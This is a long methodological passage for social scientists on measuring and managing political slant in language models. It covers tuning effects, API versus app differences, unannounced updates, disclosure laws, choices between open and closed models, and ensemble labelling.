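Bladon and Bent wrote 79 short accounts of conflicts between two countries. In one, a country shoots down a foreign military aircraft that has entered its airspace. They asked the model which country acted more justifiably, and it had to answer A or B. They used the probabilities the model assigned to the two letters, rather than the letter it printed, and expressed them as log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio between them. Zero means no preference, +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in a country's favour, and +3 about 20 to 1.

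A model might pick A regardless of the text or favor whichever country the text names first, so Bladon and Bent ran every pair of countries in both orders and averaged the results. They also wrote versions with the first country as the aggressor and versions with it as the defender. In addition, they asked which country acted *less* justifiably, because a real preference for China should reverse the answer. The main results use only the 31 of 79 accounts that produced this reversal in at least 70% of the combinations of model and language.

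| Model (developer) | Favourability to China, base | Tuned | Change in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | -0.15 | +2.91 | 21 times higher |
| GLM 4 (Zhipu) | -1.47 | -0.10 | 4 times higher |
| Baichuan 2 (Baichuan) | -0.25 | +0.17 | 1.5 times higher |
| Yi 1.5 (01.AI) | -0.47 | -0.72 | About a fifth lower |

In English, all three Western models moved against China, by 0.72 to 2.04, while Qwen ended at +2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. Bladon and Bent call this an 18-fold shift, but Qwen's base model started slightly below even odds, so the change was about 21-fold.

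Qwen's result kept its direction under different wordings of the question. When Bladon and Bent replaced real countries with invented ones, tuned Qwen favoured the Chinese-sounding "Zhaodong" most and the English-sounding "Bretherland" least, so memorised facts about China cannot be the whole explanation. An instruction to answer as neutrally as possible moved the score closer to zero, from +3.09 to +1.37 on one form of the question and from -3.11 to -1.99 on the other. Researchers who add such an instruction to their prompts should not expect it to remove a bias.

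The answer format had a larger effect. When Qwen first wrote a sentence or two of reasoning, its preference for China fell to +0.84, or odds of about 2.3 to 1. Researchers who collect written answers could therefore find much less bias than those who measure the probabilities of single letters, even with the same model.

The evidence that tuning generally moves models towards the developer's own side is weaker. Six of the seven moved that way, but if both directions were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur one time in eight. A second test that accounts for the size of the shifts gives p = 0.032. GLM's base model also behaved so differently from the others that Bladon and Bent suspect it had already received some tuning. Without GLM, five of six moved that way, which is even less convincing. Only Qwen ended up clearly favourable to China.

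Some of the base models were also not very neutral. Leaving out GLM, their scores ran from -0.15 down to -0.73, which means odds of about 2 to 1 against China. Mistral's base model put less than a thousandth of its probability on A and B together, so its score is weak evidence of what it would do in running text. Yi's tuned version often began its answers with a bracket, which made it appear to have moved towards China until Bladon and Bent corrected for this. All seven models have between 7 and 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models. The accounts also leave out Taiwan, Xinjiang and other subjects on which Chinese developers would have the strongest reasons to intervene.

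### Does the bias start in pretraining or in tuning?

Bladon and Bent say that bias starts in tuning, but other researchers have found it in base models. Ceron and colleagues found that the base version of Olmo 3 already leaned in the same political direction as the tuned versions. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested more than 780 saved versions of models for social stereotypes and found that this bias appears early in pretraining and then hardly changes. In a small Olmo 2 model, most of it appeared in the first 7% of pretraining.

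These studies measure different things in different ways. Yahia and colleagues compared the probabilities a model gives to two sentences, such as one calling Italians lazy and one calling them diligent. A base model can do this as well as a tuned one. A stereotype is also a common combination of words, and the models' preferences tended to follow how often the words occur together in the corpus. In Bladon and Bent's test, a model picks the guilty party in an invented airspace dispute, so it has to apply an attitude to a new case and answer with a letter. A base model could have absorbed the attitude and still fail to show it in that format. Bladon and Bent accept that tuning may have made the test sensitive to a preference the model already had.

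A researcher could run both kinds of test on the same subject by comparing the probabilities that the base and tuned models assign to "China's response was justified" and "Japan's response was justified" at the end of each account. If the base version of Qwen already favoured the first sentence, tuning would have exposed the preference rather than created it. If the base version gave the two sentences similar probabilities here too, the case that tuning created the preference would be much stronger.

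Experiments that change one factor at a time suggest that both pretraining and tuning contribute. Bhatia and colleagues kept the base model fixed and found that tuning it on different example answers produced different stances on immigration. Christian and colleagues studied reward models, which developers usually build from an existing language model. They changed the starting model and kept the preference data and training procedure fixed.

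Reward models score single words differently depending on which base model they were built on. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", while one built on Meta's Llama gave them to variants of "Freedom". The same developer had trained both on the same preferences. Across ten leading reward models, those built on Llama ranked words about achievement higher, and those built on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher.

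Christian and colleagues then trained their own pairs of reward models. In a run with about 77,000 preferences, the gap narrowed for about the first third of training, then stopped closing. In other runs, roughly 100,000 preferences removed most of the difference between Llama and Gemma, but not the difference between either of them and Qwen. A developer can therefore collect preferences from a balanced group of raters and still get scores that partly reflect the language model the reward model was built from.

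Their title attributes these values to pretraining, but they trained their reward models from versions of Llama and Gemma that had already been instruction-tuned. The same difference appears in the word probabilities of the untuned versions, which supports their explanation but doesn't rule out that tuning contributed. A preference for love or freedom is also quite different from a left or right slant, and nobody has yet run the same experiment on political slant.

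Chance can also make models differ in bias. Yahia and colleagues compared ten models that differed only in the random numbers used in training. Their overall stereotype scores varied by about 4 percentage points, but their scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19. A difference between two models on one narrow subject may therefore be due to chance rather than to a decision by either developer.

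### When slant is a by-product of accuracy

A developer might object that a model leans left because it is accurate, and that the left happens to be right on some disputed questions. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) report results that seem to fit this objection in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. They trained reward models based on three sizes of Pythia to prefer true statements to false ones, using each of four datasets of facts from encyclopedias, school science and everyday life. They then used the models to score 13,855 pairs of left-wing and right-wing statements, each pair on the same topic. The left-wing statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, and larger models usually leaned further left.

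Fulay and colleagues found political content in about 2% of one training dataset and under 1% of the others, and removed it. They also tested whether style could explain the political lean, as it might if false statements and right-wing statements both used "not" more often. A simple model based only on three-word sequences showed a similar lean on one dataset but no clear relationship on the others.

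The lean was not largest on topics where one side disputes well-established facts, as it should be if accuracy caused it. In the study's regression, the truth-trained models favoured left-wing statements by about 0.23 points on labour unions but only 0.07 on climate change, and they favoured right-wing statements by 0.15 on the death penalty. Whether workers should have stronger unions depends largely on values, so the ability to recognise true statements does not explain a preference there. The lean may come from Pythia's pretraining, as Christian and colleagues' findings would suggest. GPT-3.5, which wrote the political statements, may also have made the left-wing ones sound more like textbook facts.

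Accuracy can explain a model's slant only on questions that evidence settles. To check how much of the slant it explains, researchers can separate those questions from ones that depend on values. They can also make sure the factual questions include truths that are awkward for each side, such as the safety of approved genetically modified food and the human causes of global warming. If a model answers the factual questions correctly, whichever side they favor, and shows no lean on the others, its slant is a by-product of accuracy. A lean that persists on questions about tax rates or unions needs another explanation.

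Even a slant that comes entirely from accuracy can distort a study's results. In silicon sampling, the model should answer as the person described would. A simulated respondent who doubts that humans are warming the planet should express that doubt, but tuning for truthfulness may push the model to give the accurate answer instead. In annotation, a model that labels false claims as hostile would make more errors on text from whichever party makes more of those claims.

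### What developers and governments say they want

Some developers describe the political behaviour they want from their models. In its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI tells the assistant to take an objective point of view by default and not to pursue its own agenda. Lambert points out that outsiders cannot check whether the training data followed such a document or whether the finished model behaves in line with the instructions given to raters. A researcher can cite the document as evidence of the company's intentions, but would have to measure the model's behaviour separately.

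A US executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truthfulness about facts and ideological neutrality. The neutrality principle bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to write both principles into their contracts. Vendors can meet the transparency requirement by giving the agency documents such as the system prompt or evaluation results, but they do not have to publish anything, so social scientists may learn nothing from it. Social scientists may still notice the effects, because a company that tunes its general model to win federal contracts also changes the model that universities use.

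Buyl and colleagues doubt that such rules can work. They argue that whoever enforces neutrality can abuse the power, because people disagree about what is neutral. They say regulators would do better to require openness about design choices. Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, says in Dolan (2026), *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, that neutrality "cannot even be defined, let alone achieved".

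Developers who tune for neutrality have to define it well enough to compute a reward. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro write one left-leaning and one right-leaning answer on each topic. A judge then placed the trained model's answers on a scale between the two, and those at the midpoint earned the highest reward for balance. A second reward discouraged refusals and empty hedging. After training with only about 500 prompts for each of the two goals, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's score for treating opposing topics alike rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, above every leading commercial model in the comparison.

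A developer can change a model's measured slant considerably with a dataset small enough to write in a few days. The midpoint that counts as balanced here depends on the two sample answers, so a more moderate left-leaning sample would move it to the right. When a topic depends on a settled fact, an answer halfway between a true sample and a false one would score highest for balance but still be partly wrong.

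## Checking what the service changes after training

A model's answers can change after its training ends. Most researchers use a model through a company's service, and the company can alter the model's input and output without changing its weights. Researchers usually send prompts from a program through an application programming interface (API), which leaves out some of the additions in public apps such as ChatGPT.

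In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent the same test questions to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the app and the API, within seconds of each other and with memory switched off. The API scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the one between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4. Adding copies of the apps' system prompts circulating online changed some API results but did not reliably close the gap. Companies rarely disclose which version answers in the app, so part of the gap may come from comparing slightly different models.

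| Layer | What it can do to a dataset | Would a researcher notice? |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Tilt every answer on a subject | Rarely, unless the company publishes the prompt |
| Content filter | Remove answers on sensitive subjects | Yes, if the script records errors |
| Refusal by the model | Leave gaps, or put vague answers in their place | Open refusals, yes; vague answers, often not |
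| Routing | Mix several models or machines in one dataset | Not from the text of the answers |
| Web search | Bring in today's news or other people's opinions | Sometimes, from citations |
| Memory of the user | Fit the answers to the account holder | Only by comparing with memory off |
| Update | Change the measure partway through | Only by repeating earlier prompts |
| Retirement | Make the study impossible to rerun | Yes |

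### Filters, refusals, routing and search

Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, asked models to repeat Wikipedia articles. For some articles, DeepSeek's service returned only an error code and the words "Content Exists Risk". A script that skips failed requests would lose these texts, and the losses would not be random, because DeepSeek refused under 3% of all articles but 31% of those on subjects censored in China. Companies also differ in what they refuse. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025) reports tests in which Gemini answered only 2% of prompts about elections, while ChatGPT answered most.

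GPT-5 sometimes returned something other than the requested article without openly refusing. A search for phrases such as "I can't repeat" misses these cases. In annotation, a model could label a text "neutral" instead of judging it, and the output would look like any other label.

Refusals can also depend on who is asking. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) reports 7,500 conversations in which scripted users revealed a randomly assigned political identity through small talk before asking about a subject. On abortion, Claude took a position with 35% of strongly conservative users and almost nobody else. If refusals followed the same pattern in silicon sampling, a researcher who deleted them would be left with opinions almost only from strong conservatives. Timoneda therefore counts refusals as results rather than missing data.

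A routing service decides which model or machine handles each request. Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026), in *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, tested OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many hosting companies. They had eight open-weight models label sentences from British manifestos for ideology, 100 times per sentence. They set the temperature, which controls randomness in word choice, to zero, so the labels should not have varied. Depending on the model, 26% to 92% of sentences received the same label every time. For five of the eight models, most of the variation arose within a single hosting company, so choosing one host would not have solved the problem. On the team's own hardware, each sentence received the same label every time.

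Web search can bring opinions as well as facts into a model's answers. The Decoder (2025) reports that in July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 looked up posts by Elon Musk, the company's owner, before answering some questions about its own views. xAI then added an instruction against this to the system prompt. In silicon sampling, a model with search could find the published results of the survey it is meant to predict. Wang and colleagues could not turn off search in the Gemini app, so they had to ask the model not to use it.

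### How xAI moved Grok's politics with instructions

Grok is the best-documented case of a political shift made without retraining. These are the main changes in 2025 and xAI's account of them:

- In February, Grok briefly withheld results saying that Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without approval, as Nolan reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (2025).
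- On 14 May, a change to the prompt led Grok to post about "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement carried by IT-Online, xAI called the change unauthorised and undertook to publish its system prompts.
- Over the 4 July weekend, xAI changed the published prompt itself. The new text told Grok to assume that some media information is biased, according to Fortune (2025), and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims.
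- On 7 July, an update brought old instructions back into use for 16 hours, according to the xAI statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Grok praised Hitler during this episode. xAI apologised and blamed the instructions, not the underlying model.
- On 11 July, xAI told Grok not to "blindly trust" mainstream media, and on 15 July it restored an earlier prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers. Both dates come from The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*.

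The New York Times tested how these instructions affected Grok's answers by asking it 41 political questions through the API, adding the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. With the 11 July prompt, the answers to more than half the questions were further right than before, especially on government and the economy. Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. A version sold to businesses without these instructions gave more neutral answers to the same questions.

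Changing only the prompt is a better test than comparing old posts from the live chatbot, because xAI also launched a new model, Grok 4, the same month. But this method depends on the published prompts being complete. xAI blamed the antisemitic posts partly on a sentence telling Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Willison points out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this sentence does not appear in the published history.

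A researcher who used Grok on X to label texts throughout July 2025 would have collected labels under at least four sets of instructions. The researcher could not have told from the labels alone when the instructions changed.

Researchers can also look for such steering using only the model's answers. *Don't Change My View* (2025) tests one method on Grok 4's published prompt and a copy rewritten to favour a conservative Christian worldview. The results suggest that the method works on prompts of the length used in real products, though this part of the test used only one pair of prompts.

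### What ChatGPT remembers about the user

An app can also give two people different answers on the same day. ChatGPT's memory draws on a user's earlier conversations, which may reveal the user's job, home state or political party.

In the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), researchers at Princeton measured the political effect of ChatGPT's memory just before the November 2026 US midterm elections. They recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension sent each question four times through the participant's own account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two language models, which were not told which answers had used memory, then rated the slant of each answer from -3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans).

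ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice, so the team took the average gap in slant between answers with and without memory, then subtracted the gap between two answers given under the same setting. The remaining difference was 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. Answers also moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the participant's own party. The judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers about how to vote, so most of the difference lay in what the answers emphasised.

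These results are preliminary, and the team expects the numbers may change. Even with memory off, ChatGPT can often see a user's name and approximate location, so the comparison may miss some of the personalisation. The average effect is small, but it would matter to a researcher who labels texts through a personal account. Every label could lean slightly towards that researcher's politics, and rerunning the texts through the same account would not reveal this.

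### Changes nobody announces

Dai and colleagues built AI Watchman to track changes in language models' refusals over time. Every two weeks, it asks several models to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia articles on 421 subjects and records the refusals. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for articles about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate for articles about abortion rose from 0% to 20%, in the same week that Texas legislators passed a bill against abortion pills. OpenAI announced neither change, and we cannot conclude from the timing alone that politics caused them.

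The percentages are based on few articles. The whole rise to 20% came from two newly refused pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". AI Watchman also normally sends each article only once per round, so as a check, Dai and colleagues sent several articles 100 times each to GPT-4.1, whose refusals on abortion had risen too. It openly refused the article "Abortion" 88 times and avoided repeating it the other 12 times. It never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated article included as a control.

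GPT-4.1 also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times out of 100, although the regular rounds had recorded no refusal for that article, so a single request can miss a text that the model usually refuses. The repeated requests show that GPT-4.1 was refusing these articles in September, but there is no equally thorough count from August. In *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, Metaxa and Engler (2026) therefore write only that refusals on Israel "may have substantially increased". Metaxa helped build AI Watchman. The paper also reports that GPT-5's refusals on abortion returned to their former level a week later, so a study that checked the model only before and after collecting its data could have missed the change.

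Behaviours other than refusal can change too. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, held 20-turn conversations with ChatGPT models about conspiracies and delusions. They report that one API model reversed its behaviour within two months. Both API models they tested have "latest" in their names, and Timoneda and Vallejo Vera warn that OpenAI updates such models without announcing it.

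A new release can also change the answers for only some users. Timoneda compared Grok 3 with Grok 4.3 and found that the newer version no longer shifted its answers on abortion towards liberal users' views but still shifted them towards conservative users' views. A test that asks each version for its opinion without describing a user could miss this change.

### The same labels, month after month

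When a study uses labels in a regression, small changes in the labels can matter more than refusals. Barrie, Palmer and Spirling (2024) ran the same labelling tasks with the same model over several months. In a separate test, they repeated one task many times and averaged the output. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera, who summarise the work, report substantial variation in both tests, which had important effects on regression estimates and their statistical significance. Researchers using the same texts, prompt and model name could therefore find an effect in April but not in August.

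Barrie, Palmer and Spirling also had paid online workers do the labelling repeatedly. The workers' results varied less from run to run than the language models' did, except that Llama, an open-weight model installed on the researchers' own computers, varied less than the workers.

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera accept most of this but call the comparison with people lopsided, because it sets several models against a single pool of workers, which will naturally vary less. A fair test would use several pools, such as a new group of research assistants each month. This objection weakens the claim that human coders are more consistent, but not the finding that the same model gave different results over time, which doesn't depend on a comparison with people.

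They also argue that the Llama result makes this mostly a problem with closed models. In their own tests, the open-weight model Gemma 4 labelled political advertisements three times and scored 0.5128, 0.5124 and 0.5144 on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. But Higton and colleagues found that open-weight models also gave unstable labels when other companies hosted them, which narrows the claim. To avoid this, researchers need to control the machine that runs the model as well as have a copy of the weights.

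Timoneda and Vallejo Vera point out that a few changed labels on influential observations can move a regression estimate even when the F1 score hardly changes. They recommend repeating the regression with the labels from each run and reporting the spread of the estimates.

Once a closed model is retired, researchers can no longer repeat its runs, and replacing it can change the findings. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, had three leading models apply the same scoring guide to the same work tasks to estimate how exposed jobs are to AI. The highest average score was 3.6 times the lowest. Depending on the model, the estimated effect at county level was either negative and significant or positive and insignificant. Anyone who replicates a study after its model has been retired may get results that differ in a similar way, and cannot check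 whether the original model would still have given the published result.

### Checks during data collection

Researchers can start by checking whether the model's name includes a date. "gpt-5.4-2026-03-05" refers to a dated version, while the model behind "gpt-5.3-chat-latest" can change at any time. Even with a dated name, the company could still change its filters.

The API is usually better for annotation and silicon sampling, because requests carry no hidden app prompt by default and the researcher can leave out search and memory. A study of what the public sees should use the app, with fresh accounts or real users' accounts depending on the question. Some companies let researchers compare their collection dates with changes to the app's prompt. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude app, and *Claude system prompts as a git timeline* (Willison, 2026) makes their history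 searchable by date.

Researchers should save every raw answer with its time, settings, error messages and any information about the host, as well as the final label. Other researchers can then repeat the analysis and look for a break in the data after the model is retired, though they can't rerun the model itself.

The most direct check is a small set of test prompts, sent before data collection starts and at regular intervals until it ends. The set should include texts that the model labels the same way every time and borderline texts, whose labels are likely to change first. Metaxa and Engler recommend sending each prompt 15 to 25 times. With 20 repeats, a text that the model labels hostile half the time will usually receive that label in 28% to 72% of the answers, so a single text can reveal only large changes. Thirty such texts give 600 answers per round, enough to detect a shift of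 about six percentage points in the overall share labeled hostile.

The order of the main texts also matters. If a researcher labels all the Conservative manifestos in March and all the Labour ones in April, an update between the two will look like a difference between the parties. Shuffling the texts first spreads the effect of the update across both parties. If the test prompts show a shift partway through, the researcher can relabel all the texts with one version in a short period, then send the test prompts again at the end to check that nothing has changed.

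## Choosing a model by what can be inspected

Researchers who run their own copy of a model do not have to watch for unannounced updates, because nobody else can change it. They can also examine parts of its history that providers of closed services do not disclose.

| What a researcher can check | Closed model | Open-weight model | Open-data model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | A general description | Usually a general description | The text itself |
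| Stages of tuning | The finished model only | Often the base model and the finished one | Often every stage, with its data |
| Version | The name the company gives it | The file itself | The file itself |
| Repeat runs | Until the company changes or retires the model | Indefinitely | Indefinitely |
| Internal probabilities | For a few likely words at most | For every possible next word | For every possible next word |

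Access to the training text also helps researchers check whether a simulated sample matches a published poll only because the model memorised the poll's results. Stoltz and colleagues cite an experiment in which a small Qwen model reproduced every five-token sequence in 223 questions from a public mathematics test. With an open-data model, researchers can search the corpus for the poll, although they may miss a paraphrase or a translation. They should search early and save the results, because open data can disappear. EleutherAI, for example, no longer offers the Pile for download because of copyright problems.

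### What developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of information they could publish about their main model. The average was 40.69, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Part of the fall may come from the method, since the team rewrote many indicators and had to gather the information itself for six companies. But some companies also stopped publishing information they had published before.

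The total score is a poor guide for social scientists. Nine of the 100 indicators concern computing power and its environmental impact, and only one covers the instructions given to people who write training data. A company could gain several points by publishing its energy and water use without revealing anything about political slant. Individual indicators are more useful, such as those on the mix of languages and subjects in the training data, the default system prompt and the log of changes to the model. Training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about, and none adequately reported how far it overlapped with the tests used to evaluate the model.

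### What the law makes them disclose

Since August 2025, the EU has required developers to publish a summary of the training content of each new general-purpose model, using a fixed template. The requirement also covers models with open-source licences, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older models. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

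The template calls for a list of the top 10% of the web domains a developer has scraped, or a shorter list from small companies. Social scientists could use such a list to compare the newspapers and partisan blogs in a closed model's corpus, much as Ceron and colleagues did for Olmo, but so far they have had none to use. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major provider. The AI Accountability Lab's later count, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, found that no provider had named the specific websites it crawls.

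OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is typical in this respect. In the space for domain names, OpenAI lists categories such as "legal and government resources" and "region-specific portals". It gives the amount of text as more than 10 trillion tokens, the template's highest bracket, and describes the text as multilingual with "strong English coverage". The only large public dataset it names is Common Crawl. The template has no question about how developers score page quality or instruct raters. Its data-processing section covers copyright and illegal content, so even a complete answer would leave out much of what shapes a model's politics.

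California requires less detail. Since January 2026, developers have had to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 3111*). OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all its systems in five short paragraphs and names no dataset. It says data collection began in about 2018, whereas the EU summary dates GPT-6 Astra's crawled data from about March 2013. The law firm Goodwin (2026) describes Anthropic's disclosure as more structured. xAI sued to stop the law, but a federal judge refused to block it in March 2026 (Claims Journal, *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law*, 2026), and the case went to appeal.

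None of these disclosures would let a social scientist predict a model's slant. "Government resources" could mean European statistics or Chinese state news. Even a full list of websites would not show how often the developer repeated each page or how it tuned the model. Orr (2026) similarly objects in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that the laws cover what a dataset contains but leave the practices and reasons behind it hidden. Ai2 publishes almost everything about Olmo 3, yet Ceron and colleagues still had to prompt the model to find out its political leaning. The large corpora they studied have such similar political content that knowing the corpus would do little to show which of two models leans further.

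The summaries can still help researchers rule out bad comparisons. OpenAI says it used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to write some of the training data for GPT-6 Astra. Checking GPT-6 Astra's labels against those of GPT-5.5 therefore compares a model with one that helped write its training data.

### The case against closed models

Arthur Spirling, a political scientist, argued in 2023 that researchers should use open-weight models, which they can save and run again. Barrie, Palmer and Spirling later compared closed models with crowdsourced coding, in a paper that Timoneda and Vallejo Vera summarise. A researcher can't hire the same crowd twice, but a different crowd gives similar answers on average. A finding from a closed model, however, may depend on one tool that its owner can change or withdraw. Palmer, Smith and Spirling (2024) therefore want researchers who use a proprietary model to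 justify the choice explicitly.

Using a model with a dated name may not ensure that it stays the same. Stoltz and colleagues cite a finding by Ollion and colleagues that OpenAI's models may change even within a version. They add that companies such as OpenAI have no scientific reason to keep a model stable. Researchers also have to send their texts to the company, which may be unacceptable for confidential interviews.

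These are strong arguments about replication, but they do not show that closed models are more biased. An open-weight model with a slant will give the same slanted labels as long as anyone keeps the file. Its advantage is that critics can run it on new texts years later and find the slant, even if the original researchers missed it.

Stoltz and colleagues advise researchers to start with a small, open model and to use the smallest one that performs well on texts they have coded by hand for their own task. More people can run a small model on their own computers and so repeat the study. The memory a model needs is roughly the number of weights times the bits used to store each one. At 32 bits, 3 billion weights take up 12 gigabytes, about the limit of an ordinary graphics card costing around $300. Rounding each weight to 4 bits, which is called quantisation, lets a model with 24 billion weights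 fit in the same space. Quantisation can change some answers, so researchers should test the rounded copy they will use.

### Reasons to use a closed model anyway

The best closed models may make fewer mistakes than open ones, and a lower error rate limits how far a slant can distort the results. Suppose a model sorts equal numbers of posts from two parties into hostile and not hostile. If it mislabels 5% of all posts, then in the worst case, where every error widens the gap between the parties' shares of hostile posts, the gap is overstated by 10 percentage points. If it mislabels 15%, the gap could be overstated by 30 points. A closed model with a third of the errors may therefore be the safer choice, even though nobody can inspect it.

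Argyle and colleagues also note that larger models can generally do more, and suggest trying models of different sizes and from different companies. Stoltz and colleagues reply that larger or newer models do not perform best on every task, and that searching for a fixed list of words sometimes works better than any language model.

The gap in general ability between open and closed models has also become small. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (September 2026) put the best open model three points behind the closed leader, at 60% of the price, and estimated that open models lag by about four months. Mozilla campaigns for open software, and none of these figures measures how well a model labels manifestos. "Open" here also means only that the weights can be downloaded. The gap could be much larger for models with open training data.

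Either closed or open-weight models can be cheaper. A team without suitable hardware can start using a closed model immediately and pay only for the texts it labels. Paying another company to host an open-weight model is similarly convenient, but the team no longer controls the machine, and Higton and colleagues found unstable labels under that arrangement. Stoltz and colleagues warn that OpenAI's prices, which investors subsidise, could rise once researchers have built their prompts around its models.

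Researchers who study AI products can't choose a model for how easily it can be inspected, because they have to test what people use. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models would be easier to inspect than ChatGPT, but they are not the models voters ask for advice.

### Why open weights do not settle the matter

Developers who release weights often disclose little else. In the transparency index, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba have far more influential open models but averaged 30, which is below the average for all companies. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the training data information that the Open Source Initiative requires in its definition of open-source AI.

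Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Replacing a closed American model with one of these exchanges one company's undisclosed decisions for another's. Bladon and Bent found a preference for China in Qwen. This does not rule out using Qwen to label German speeches on pensions, which have little to do with China, but it would be a poor choice for labelling news about Taiwan unless tests on that material showed otherwise.

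Avoiding Chinese models altogether is difficult too. Ai2 used answers from DeepSeek R1 to tune Olmo 3, so researchers who choose Olmo for its openness still get a model that learned partly from a Chinese one, but they can read those answers.

### When a second model helps

Researchers often run several models and take the average or the majority label. This works well when the models make unrelated mistakes. If three models each mislabel 20% of texts, independently of one another, the majority is wrong only when at least two of them are:

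3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

The error rate falls from 20% to 10.4%. But by the same calculation, voting raises the error rate on texts that most models get wrong. If each model mislabels 60% of sarcastic posts, the majority mislabels 64.8% of them. Voting can therefore improve overall accuracy while reducing accuracy for a party whose supporters are more sarcastic.

Averaging does not reduce a slant that all the models share. Suppose nine models estimate the percentage of a party's posts that are hostile. Each estimate is 5 percentage points too high because of a shared slant, and is also off by a random amount, typically 6 points. If the random errors are independent, averaging divides their typical size by the square root of nine, from 6 points to 2, but leaves the 5-point slant unchanged. The combined estimate looks more precise, so readers have more reason to trust it even though it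 is still biased.

Texts coded by people can show which situation applies. Suppose two models each mislabel 100 of 500 texts. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on about 20 texts. If they are both wrong on 70, the second model adds much less information than it seems to. The researcher should then read those 70 texts. If most of the errors make the same party look hostile, the models probably share a slant. If the errors affect both parties equally, the texts may just be hard to label.

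Some of the 70 may be the human coders' mistakes. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera cite an audit of ten widely used test sets in which at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong on average. They combine open-weight models to make estimates more precise after human labels have corrected them, and they do not rely on the combination to remove bias.

The choice of models therefore matters more than their number. Three versions of GPT are likely to share training text and raters, and even to have been trained on one another's answers. A model from another company is tuned differently, but probably trained on mostly the same web pages. For a study of China's image in the press, a Chinese and an American model would be a useful pair because their known slants run in opposite directions. Agreement between them is better evidence than agreement between two American models. If they disagree, the average of their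 answers may not be neutral, because opposite slants cancel only when they are equally strong.

### Which model for which study

For annotation, the first choice is a small open-weight model run on the researcher's own machine, or an open-data model if it labels the hand-coded texts about as well. Before seeing any results, the researcher should decide how much improvement would justify switching to a closed model. That threshold is better based on error in the comparison being studied, such as the difference between two parties, than on overall accuracy. A second model from another developer is worth running on the same texts to find those the two models label differently.

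Silicon sampling also calls for open weights, because the researcher needs the probability of each possible answer and should compare the base model with the tuned one. If the real survey's results are already public, an open-data model is preferable, since the researcher can search its training text for them. If only a closed model gives usable answers, an unpublished survey is a much safer test than an old one.

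A study of what the public reads or hears from AI should test the product itself, even if its owner conceals information about it, and limit its findings to the dates of the test. A study of where a bias comes from needs an open-data model with saved versions from each stage of training, such as Olmo 3.

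## Testing a model for political slant

Before using a model, a researcher can test whether its answers lean left or right. Tests range from multiple-choice questionnaires, which hardly resemble how people use chatbots, to writing tasks taken from real conversations. The same model can look left-wing on one test and neutral on another.

### Political questionnaires

One popular questionnaire is the Political Compass Test, a website with 62 statements such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Users choose one of four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The site then places them on two scales, economic left to right and libertarian to authoritarian. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* defends the test as a consistent way to compare many models and cites evidence that models lean the same way on different questionnaires.

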